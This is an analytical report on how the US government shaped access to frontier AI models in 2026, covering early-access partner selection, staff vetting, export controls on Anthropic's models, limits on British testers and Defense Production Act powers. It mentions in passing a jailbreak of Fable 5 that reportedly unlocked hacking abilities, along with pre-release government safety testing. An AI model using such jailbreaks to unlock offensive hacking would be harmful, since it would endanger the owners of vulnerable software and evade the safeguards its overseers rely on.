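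Labs rarely have that information, so Khawam and Schnabel want the government to help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) tells the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. It lists help with vetting staff as one possibility. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that participation is voluntary. The agencies could keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation, which might reduce the conflict with California law. But a lab would find it hard to reject that recommendation, so an agency could influence who builds the lab's models without issuing an order.

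### The case for a citizens-only rule

The nearest thing to an official argument for a stricter rule is a March 2026 court declaration by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. According to Dong, he argued that Anthropic's many foreign staff increased the risk from adversaries when those employees are subject to national intelligence laws. Michael was defending the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, so he had a reason to stress the danger, but it is real. A government can threaten an engineer's family, and nobody can recall stolen weights. Citizenship is also quick to check, while vetting depends on honest answers and may miss pressure that begins after hiring.

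Citizenship is poor evidence of loyalty. A citizens-only rule would exclude a Canadian with no ties to any hostile state but admit an American with large debts. It would also exclude permanent residents, whom export law allows to receive controlled technology. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told The Information that the government is particularly worried about Chinese citizens. That concern supports strong controls on specific kinds of access more than a ban on every foreigner.

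The other objection is that excluded researchers would help a competitor. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the June order would lead many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China (Fortune, 2026). China has created a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, but so far it has had little success recruiting foreigners. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one researcher had made the opposite move, according to The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). That ratio reflects a period when American labs were open to Chinese researchers, so it doesn't show where those researchers would go if the labs shut them out. People returning home also face fewer obstacles than foreigners moving to China for the first time.

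## Government influence over which customers get a model first

When officials help choose a model's first users, some customers get a lead over others, whereas if the government only tests the model, all customers wait the same few weeks and can buy it on the same day. Officials also have to learn who the lab's customers are, which testers don't need to know. And unlike testing, which has an end, the choice has to be made again each time another organisation asks to join.

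In Executive Order 14409, Trump demanded that labs give testers early access to models and work with officials to "select trusted partners", Scientific American noted. Anthropic had by then been choosing partners for two months.

### How the labs chose their first users

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in early April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from the public because it lacked strong enough safeguards against misuse. The programme's web page, *Project Glasswing*, lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and set aside up to $100 million in free usage for participants.

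The White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials including David Sacks believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. If they were right, each new partner might have slowed the service for existing users, including the NSA. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Officials were therefore trying to influence who could use a model weeks before Trump signed an order on the subject.

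On June 2, the day he signed it, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) credits several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the government, but doesn't explain how the company overcame the objection. It says Anthropic chose the new partners because a successful attack on any one partner's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners were based in more than 15 countries, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

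OpenAI has a similar group, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. Both labs often gave early access to their major business customers, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The selection process wasn't neutral before the government got involved, because labs have commercial reasons to favour some applicants. One of Glasswing's launch partners, for example, was the cloud division of Amazon, which invests in Anthropic.

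### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

In June the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The April objection was to a model that partners were already using.

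Axios' source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's tests partly support this. On ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, the strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But when OpenAI tested it on the code of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but didn't build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below the company's "critical" level of hacking risk.

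Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24. According to Axios, Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told staff the same day that a limited preview was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible, The Information reported. In a public post quoted by the Center for American Progress, he was blunter, opening with "Bad news" and saying that OpenAI had planned an open launch.

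The preview began on June 26 with three models: Sol, the most powerful; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as competitive with the older GPT-5.5 at half the price. So most customers had to wait even for a model whose main advantage to them was its lower price, although OpenAI reported that all three had become better at hacking.

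OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from businesses, security teams and foreign partners who needed them. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean that it picked them and then sent officials a list. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI said the government had to clear customers first. Axios also described the partners as government-approved. Government approval seems more likely, since the other two accounts are more specific and OpenAI's statement is compatible with them. None of the accounts mentions officials rejecting a company that OpenAI wanted, so it is unclear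 how much the approval changed the list.

CAISI continued testing during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, during which OpenAI made many changes, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

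On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". The official's statement is correct about the executive order but less convincing as an account of what happened, because OpenAI said it had received a green light, and it had kept the models from most customers until then. All three models went on general release on July 9.

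### Where the figure of 100 organisations comes from

More than 100 companies and institutions had early access to Mythos 5, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). The GPT-5.6 group was much smaller, at around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The two groups are easy to confuse because Lutnick partially restored access to Mythos 5 on June 26, the same day OpenAI began its GPT-5.6 preview.

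| Group | Date in 2026 | Approximate size | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | April | 50 | Anthropic |
| Expansion the White House opposed | April | 70 more | Anthropic proposed it |
| Second Glasswing group | June 2 | 150 more, in over 15 countries | Anthropic, after working with the government |
| GPT-5.6 preview | June 26 | 20 | OpenAI, apparently with government approval |
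| Partial return of Mythos 5 | June 26 | More than 100, all in the US | The Commerce Department |

The last figure comes from press accounts. The department did not say how many organisations there were or how it had chosen them, according to GovCon Wire, a trade publication for government contractors. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for security researchers, noted that the list was not public. OpenAI didn't name its 20 partners either, or say what kinds of organisations they were. A company that was left out therefore had no published standard to aim for.

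### The July report of government control

On July 17, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which companies and other organisations could use the newest models. One person said that Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies get new models. One person, possibly the same one, said that future rollouts to partners would need explicit government approval of who could take part. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) presented this approval requirement as an established fact, but a single anonymous source is not enough to establish it.

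A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases, that labs can decline testing, and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model. That presumably includes choosing partners, which contradicts CNBC's sources. Lutnick's list of organisations for Mythos 5 is hard to reconcile with the official's account, although the list came from an export control that he lifted four days later.

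Later releases suggest that the government's influence is strongest over models with fewer safeguards against hacking, which is a narrower claim than CNBC's. In September, Anthropic coordinated with the government over access to Mythos 5.1, which has fewer of these safeguards, while Fable 5.1 went straight to paying customers. Customers who need a model like Mythos 5.1 can expect officials to have a say in who gets it, but there is less reason to worry about access to the public version.

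### What it costs to be left out

Part of the cost to a business is easy to estimate. Suppose a company was spending $10,000 a day on GPT-5.5 and could have moved all that work to Terra at half the price. OpenAI had planned an open launch on June 26, so the 13-day wait cost the company $65,000. A competitor with preview access could have saved that money. It could also have spent those two weeks building a product on Sol, an advantage that is harder to estimate.

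A hospital or a water company that has to wait for a model loses the chance to check its own software for flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an Anthropic update dated May 22, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. An organisation outside the programme still benefits when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs software that it uses. But nobody in the programme is likely to check a billing system that a hospital's own staff wrote.

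Fixes to shared software can also endanger outsiders. When a vendor publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Partners who know about the flaw beforehand can prepare, while a small organisation with one overworked technician may be among the last to install the update.

Other tools can partly make up for not getting a model first. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which uses its public models to scan code and suggest repairs. APPA, a trade group for local utilities, runs a programme funded by the Energy Department that helps public power utilities assess their security, according to S&P Global. These assessments can identify a utility's weaknesses, but they don't give it a frontier model to search its code.

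The early-access groups are also tiny compared with the number of users who will need these tools. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and developers to need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 members would be at most 0.1% of them.

### The request to keep models from British testers

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, has voluntary arrangements with leading labs to test their models before release. On September 24, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on September 25.

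A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The British institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June, so if the policy already existed then, it did not prevent that testing.

Although the request only put the British testers second, it could leave them no chance to test a model before release. In August, officials had encouraged labs to submit models as close to launch as possible, and a lab that did so would have little time left for a second government's tests. The institute could still test the public version, but too late to find a fault before customers did.

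Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. It had not given the institute Mythos 5.1, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access. OpenAI's position is harder to judge. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that both companies launched new models on September 22, but that neither answered the publication's questions about whether they were withholding them from the institute. Anthropic also declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI to Bloomberg.

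On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request and that labs could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, added that representatives of Trump and the two labs had not immediately responded. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the original decision a ban, which is too strong for a request with no stated penalty.

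The British tests of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that Mowshowitz listed in November are consistent with the reversal. Anthropic publishes its safety reports when it releases a model, so the institute probably had access before the release. It is still unclear whether American agencies expect to get access first.

This also matters to customers outside Britain, because the American centre has stopped publishing its results. More testers may also find more faults. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, so that they can help developers find problems such as jailbreaks. The Fable 5 case supports this, since Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak despite weeks of testing by both governments.

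### Time for repairs, and who should get it

The argument for releasing a powerful hacking model in stages is that defenders can repair their software before attackers get the same tool. Glasswing's results make this persuasive because its partners found flaws faster than anyone could verify and fix them, so each extra month before wider release had some value.

Such a head start may not last long. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. On July 17 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC judged to have largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 in overall performance. That doesn't prove Kimi K3 was as good at hacking, but it suggests that holding back American models gains only limited time. Sacks, who in April was among the officials with doubts about Glasswing's expansion, was warning by late June that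 restricting access endangered Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

The GPT-5.6 preview is a weak example of staged release. The roughly 20 organisations with access can't have fixed much in thirteen days, given that Glasswing's partners had a backlog after six weeks. The delay was more useful to the government's testers, who could have had the same time without anyone choosing which companies got the model first.

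Officials can help make that choice because they know from intelligence which systems foreign hackers are targeting, and they have no sales to gain from admitting a large customer. But they can have other motives. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the power could be used "against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration", as quoted in WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026). No published account shows officials excluding a customer for political reasons. Because the lists and criteria are secret, though, an excluded company couldn't tell whether the reason was security or politics, and officials who had chosen fairly couldn't easily prove it.

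Large companies tend to do well under either kind of selection. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) described those allowed back onto Mythos 5 as major companies and government agencies. Starting with some of them makes sense because one repair by Microsoft can protect millions of customers. That reason is much weaker for a bank that uses the model on its own private systems and gains a lead over smaller banks. Anthropic's test from June was how many people an attack on the applicant's code would harm. This at least puts reach ahead of size, and a small nonprofit that maintains widely used software could pass.

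Selecting customers by nationality is a poor way to get software flaws fixed. American hospitals and power companies run software written abroad, and flaws in it are as dangerous to them as flaws in American software. Anthropic's second group of partners reflected this, but every organisation on Lutnick's list for Mythos 5 was in the United States. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the European Commission was still trying to get Mythos through Glasswing after the controls ended, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, a United Arab Emirates official, asked for strategic partners to help design the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

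Some allies may look for other suppliers. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments were concluding they would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere could benefit from such a shift because it could sell those governments an alternative.

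## Whether labs can refuse a voluntary request

A lab can legally refuse any government request under Executive Order 14409. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, and in July a White House official said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). People disagree about what would happen to a lab that refused.

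### The argument for de facto licensing

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that labs now need the government's approval in practice. His argument has four premises:

1. The government asks labs for early access to a model, or asks them to delay or limit its release.
2. A lab that refuses risks a serious penalty.
3. No published standard tells the lab what will bring the penalty.
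4. Labs comply because they fear it.

Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics was more hopeful when Trump signed the order. Stout's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) welcomed the rejection of mandatory licensing but warned that the review could still become gatekeeping that favours established labs. Two days later, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) took the disclaimer to rule out an "FDA for AI", but pointed out that a mandatory system would need the kind of benchmark the order creates. Both wrote before June 12, so neither had seen the government use export controls against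 a lab.

The disclaimer and the White House's denial don't refute Conner's argument, because Conner accepts that no law requires approval. A convincing counterexample would be a lab that refused a request, released its model and suffered no consequences. No such case has become public, although a lab that refused might prefer to keep it quiet.

Conner's conclusion depends mostly on whether refusing would harm a lab. A published standard would make the system fairer, but labs would still need approval under it. It also matters little whether they would have cooperated anyway, since a careful driver still needs a licence. But their motives matter as evidence, because if they had good reasons of their own to cooperate, their cooperation doesn't show that anyone was threatening them.

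### Requests for access and delay

OpenAI published the request it received from the government over GPT-5.6. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models." That goes well beyond the executive order, which concerns only models above a hacking threshold, but Kosiba was speaking on a panel, not announcing a policy. He didn't say which companies were taking part in the testing, so outsiders can't tell whether any had declined.

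### Whether Anthropic refused a request

The main example of a penalty is the June 12 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was a penalty for refusing only if Anthropic had refused something.

A lab can evidently agree to testing and still lose its model, as Anthropic lost Fable 5 three days after release. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the officials who later criticised Anthropic complained about its response to the jailbreak, not about a lack of access. This testing can't have been the full procedure in the executive order, because Trump signed the order only a week before the launch and the agencies had until August to write the classified benchmark. Even so, multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case.

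Three outlets give competing accounts of what happened once officials learned of the jailbreak: Tom's Hardware, in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*; Digital Today, which relayed a report in The Information; and Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

| Who gave the account | What officials wanted | How Anthropic responded |
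|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, on X | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5 | Chief executive Dario Amodei declined |
| A US official, to The Information | Fix flaws in both models | Refused |
| A senior official, to Fox Business | Fix the problem | Didn't take the request seriously enough |
| A source close to Anthropic, to Fox Business | Withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, with no details of the problem | Never refused to fix anything |

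Sacks's account was secondhand. He had left his White House post in March and said it was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. The senior official also complained of something milder than a refusal, saying Anthropic had said that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. The source close to the company denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

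The accounts are easier to reconcile if fixing the model and withdrawing it are treated as separate requests. Fable 5 was still available when the order arrived, so Anthropic had not withdrawn it when officials first asked. It is unclear whether the company refused or ran out of time. The claim that it refused to fix the jailbreak is weaker, because Anthropic later trained a new filter to do so. That work and the talks around it took over two weeks. Nobody could have done it in 90 minutes, so if that deadline is right, withdrawing the model was the only way to comply with a request to "fix or withdraw" it.

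Anthropic also disputed that there was much to fix. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair the flaws. Officials, however, told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's later tests contradict this, but officials may have believed it on June 12.

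### Safety as the reason for the order

The main objection to treating the order as a penalty is that officials were responding to a safety report and would have acted however politely Anthropic had answered. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argued that if users could easily jailbreak Fable 5, it could pose foreseeable risks large enough to prompt government intervention in other industries. Tom's Hardware relayed a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this when it discussed the jailbreak. If that suspicion was a reason for the order, no answer about the jailbreak would have fully satisfied officials.

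Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. This doesn't weaken his argument much, because a licensing authority can have a good reason to withdraw a licence. But it is evidence against reading the order purely as revenge for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Sacks also denied that the two were linked.

The administration's defence supports Conner's argument better than anything he cites. Sacks blamed Amodei's refusal, and Fox Business reported a feeling in the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply. On this account, the same model with the same flaw would have stayed on the market if the company had been more accommodating, which gives other labs reason to worry. They also have reason to worry if Anthropic's version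 is correct, because a model can then come off the market within hours even though its developer never refused to fix it.

It is harder to judge from one case how much other labs should worry. Digital Today relayed that the White House had no plan to extend the controls to other companies. That may have reassured OpenAI and Google about June, but officials could change their minds about the next model.

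The Pentagon dispute is a second example of a refusal that hurt a lab, although Anthropic refused contract terms there, not a request for access. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. A court can therefore side with a lab, but this may take too long to keep the lab's government customers. The Center for American Progress article on the August framework still described the litigation as under way months after the designation.

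### The missing standard

Labs have no guidance on which requests they can safely refuse. Some companies have seen the White House's unpublished testing framework, but it describes a voluntary procedure, and published accounts of it don't explain when the Commerce Department will use export controls. The June 12 order didn't set a standard either.

Tech Policy Press suggested that officials keep the benchmark classified but publish screening criteria based on a model's capabilities or the computing power involved, and update them as models improve. A developer would then know whether to expect a review, and so would a business planning around the developer's next model.

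Conner worries that the lack of a standard could allow political abuse. He imagines officials secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart, or holding back one lab's model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested releases its own. He presents both cases as hypothetical, and there is no evidence that either has happened, but they show what a published standard would prevent. Under the present arrangement, the Democrats in his example might never learn of the decision and so be unable to challenge it.

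### Why labs go along

Labs were cooperating with government testers before they had reason to fear export controls, so that fear can't explain why they started. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before the order against Anthropic, and that the White House had already previewed the model's abilities.

Labs have other reasons to take part. Government testers may find a dangerous flaw before criminals do. Anthropic wants the government to turn its voluntary arrangements into regulation that applies equally to every lab, and a lab that helps design the tests has some influence over what they measure. The government is a large customer. Conner notes that OpenAI signed its contract for classified work with the Pentagon a day after the government acted against Anthropic, and he is certain that OpenAI noticed that action. It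 surely did, but the contract also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the government.

These reasons explain why a lab would show officials a model, but they don't explain as well why it would hold the model back from paying customers. OpenAI, for example, would have preferred to launch GPT-5.6 openly.

Lost sales alone would justify complying only if OpenAI thought a shutdown was fairly likely or might last much longer than its own delay. OpenAI's preview lasted 13 days and Anthropic's shutdown lasted 18. If each day without the new model costs a lab the same amount, whatever the reason, refusing is the more expensive choice only if the chance of a shutdown is above 13/18, or about 72%. This rough threshold should be lower because OpenAI knew neither number on June 26, when Anthropic's shutdown had no end date, and because pulling a model after launch also strands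 customers who have begun building on it. Goodwill and government contracts probably mattered as well.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published in December, went further than Conner. It reported that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which VandeHei compared to a secret regulatory regime. If officials have rejected models, the White House's statement that no permission is required is misleading at best. But VandeHei doesn't name the models or explain what a rejection involves. The models could be Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, in which case the report adds nothing new.

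The evidence supports Conner best on delayed and limited releases. For testing alone, the labs' own interests are enough to explain what they did.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026, the New York Times reported a different kind of request. The NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

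VandeHei reported that the matter began in the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause and that it was unclear whether every lab had agreed.

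On December 5 the two companies issued a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. They also announced several restrictions:

- They had limited access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.
- They would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.
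- They were adding safeguards to both commercial and internal models, so that the models wouldn't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

They described testing their models' cryptographic abilities in the present tense and announced no pause. They defended the testing as a way to give defenders time, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

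The labs seem to have accepted part of the request. Limiting access to the findings is close to what the NSA reportedly wanted from a small team, and the defence of continued research reads like a reply to the idea of a pause. But the companies never mentioned the request, and they could have paused some of the work without saying so. On December 8, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputes having made the request, and if it made none, the labs had nothing to refuse.

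If the labs did decline to pause, the government responded in a friendly way. The White House shared the joint statement on X, along with a statement from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, praising the companies' cooperation. A penalty could still come, since only a few days have passed, but in June the export controls arrived within hours.

The difference may lie in what the government stood to lose. It knew about the weaknesses because the labs had told it, and punishing them would have discouraged further disclosures. The labs also had no new product on the market to recall. And the two companies spoke together, so officials would have had to confront both. In June, by contrast, Anthropic was on its own, and OpenAI's top lawyer was telling staff not to coordinate a response. Labs therefore seem to have more room to bargain over research than over the release of a model.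 This only helps customers a little, because they depend on releases. Some customers may also notice the new safeguards, because security teams that test encryption ask questions much like an attacker's.

### The September accord and its deadlines

The September 29 accord is also voluntary. Trump signed it with SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both sell access to frontier models through their cloud services. Their absence is evidence that companies can refuse, but only if the White House had asked them to join.

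The accord's four commitments had no dates at first. The companies agreed on some dates at a meeting with the White House's Super Intelligence Force on December 3. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Commitment | What each company will do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal monitoring | Form a team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 |
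| Outside audit | Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 |
| Technical safety controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | December 31, 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 |
| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

The deadlines are loose. A company has to hire an auditor by the end of December, but Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The board meeting is only a goal. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the company also writes the standards used to judge its own controls and faces no penalty for missing a date.

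None of the four commitments gives the government access to a model. The auditor works for the company, and the committee is part of its board. The government tests models under separate arrangements, which don't involve all the same companies. Microsoft agreed in May to let CAISI test its models but is not part of the accord. Nvidia signed the accord but is not among the developers in CAISI's announced testing agreements.

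The people overseeing the accord have influence over access. Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force and, as director of national intelligence, oversees the NSA, which sets the threshold for covered frontier models. One of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who argued in court that Anthropic's foreign staff made it a greater security risk. A lab that misses a deadline breaks no law, but it will have to explain why to officials whose goodwill it may need for its next release.

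## Laws, contracts and bills that could make access compulsory

An order under the Defense Production Act, a government contract or a new statute could each require a lab to give the government early access. Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June, can keep a model from foreigners but don't give government testers the right to use it.

### The Defense Production Act

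On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry, because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models without restrictions. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, published the next day, Rozenshtein (2026) worked out what the government could demand of an AI company under each of the act's powers. Hegseth wanted new terms for a model the Pentagon already had. Early access also raises the question of whether the same powers cover a model that nobody outside the lab has used.

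#### Demanding information

In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power to require AI labs to report on their models, including those still in training. This set a precedent for demanding reports on a model before its release. Republicans called the requirement overreach at the time.

The word "information" less clearly covers the model itself. The section, 50 U.S.C. § 4555, lets the president inspect a company's records, premises and property as well as demand reports. Officials could argue that a model's weights are property and that testing them is inspection. The lab could reply that a right to inspect a machine doesn't include a right to run it for a month, and that the section exists to help administer a law about industrial supply. The lab has the better argument, and Biden's order doesn't help the government much because it required reports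 and test results, not access to the model.

Reports alone would give officials only part of what they want. A lab can describe how its model did on the lab's own hacking tests, but it can't report a score on the NSA's classified benchmark unless officials show its staff the tasks.

#### Putting government orders first

The act also lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work. The government uses this power regularly, including for software. Rozenshtein explains that applying it to AI would move the government to the front of the queue for the same product everyone else gets.

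A priority order puts the government ahead of other customers, but a model has no customers before release. The regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", which seems to describe a model that the lab offers to nobody. This defence gets weaker once trusted partners have the model, because the lab is then supplying it to someone. The Commerce Department can also direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise reject.

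#### Forcing a contract or dividing up supply

Two broader powers are the government's most likely route to an unreleased model. The president can require a company to accept a contract and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used these powers to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. Presidents used them again for medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but courts have rarely tested them.

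Lawyers disagree about whether the government can require a company to supply something it doesn't normally make. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency have maintained that it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, objects that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant that power.

The outcome therefore depends on whether an unreleased model counts as an existing product or a new one. Rozenshtein considers two demands the Pentagon might have made of Anthropic. Removing the usage restrictions from Claude's contract would arguably leave the product unchanged, but forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards would look much more like ordering a new product.

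An unreleased model falls between the two. It already exists, and the lab's staff may use it every day, so officials wouldn't be asking the lab to build it. But the lab doesn't sell it and may never do so. The government's case would be strongest for a finished model a week before launch and weakest for an early version with half its safeguards missing. A demand from testers for a version with the safeguards removed would be closer to forced retraining, unless the lab already kept such a version for its own tests. The government could also point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

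The allocation power might let officials choose a model's first customers. A president could try to reserve a new model for federal agencies and power companies for a few months, just as he can divide copper between the army and civilian factories. Nobody knows whether a court would accept this. One reason for doubt is that copper was scarce, whereas a lab can serve another customer without taking the model away from anyone else until it runs out of computing capacity.

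#### Challenging an order

A lab that ignored an order would risk criminal penalties. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the act applies to AI, expects a lab would comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days to get. That may still be too slow if the order demands access to an unreleased model. If the lab had to hand over a copy of the weights, it would already have lost control of its most valuable secret by the time it won.

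Customers would have less protection than the lab. If a government order took so much of a lab's computing capacity that a hospital's service failed, the hospital would struggle to get damages from the lab, because another section of the act, § 4557, shields companies from liability for what they do to comply.

#### Whether the act is still in force

Congress has to renew most of the act periodically. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives September 30, 2026 as the expiry date and lists four sections that never expire. These include the liability shield but none of the powers to compel a company.

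In October the administration announced it was using funding under the act to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. This suggests that the act remained in force after its September deadline, but it isn't conclusive, because spending money under the act is different from compelling a company to do something. A lab that received an order would therefore want its lawyers to check the expiry date first.

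In April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 to advance the DPA Modernization Act, a bill to renew and revise the Defense Production Act. The bill would let more officials collect information under the existing act, but the example in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* is information about how federal agencies plan to use the act, which is very different from a power to test AI models.

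Hegseth never carried out his threat. Lawfare reported that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped it in favour of blacklisting Anthropic. The threat may still have been useful to him, since a company can give in before a court has the chance to rule that the government lacks the power.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

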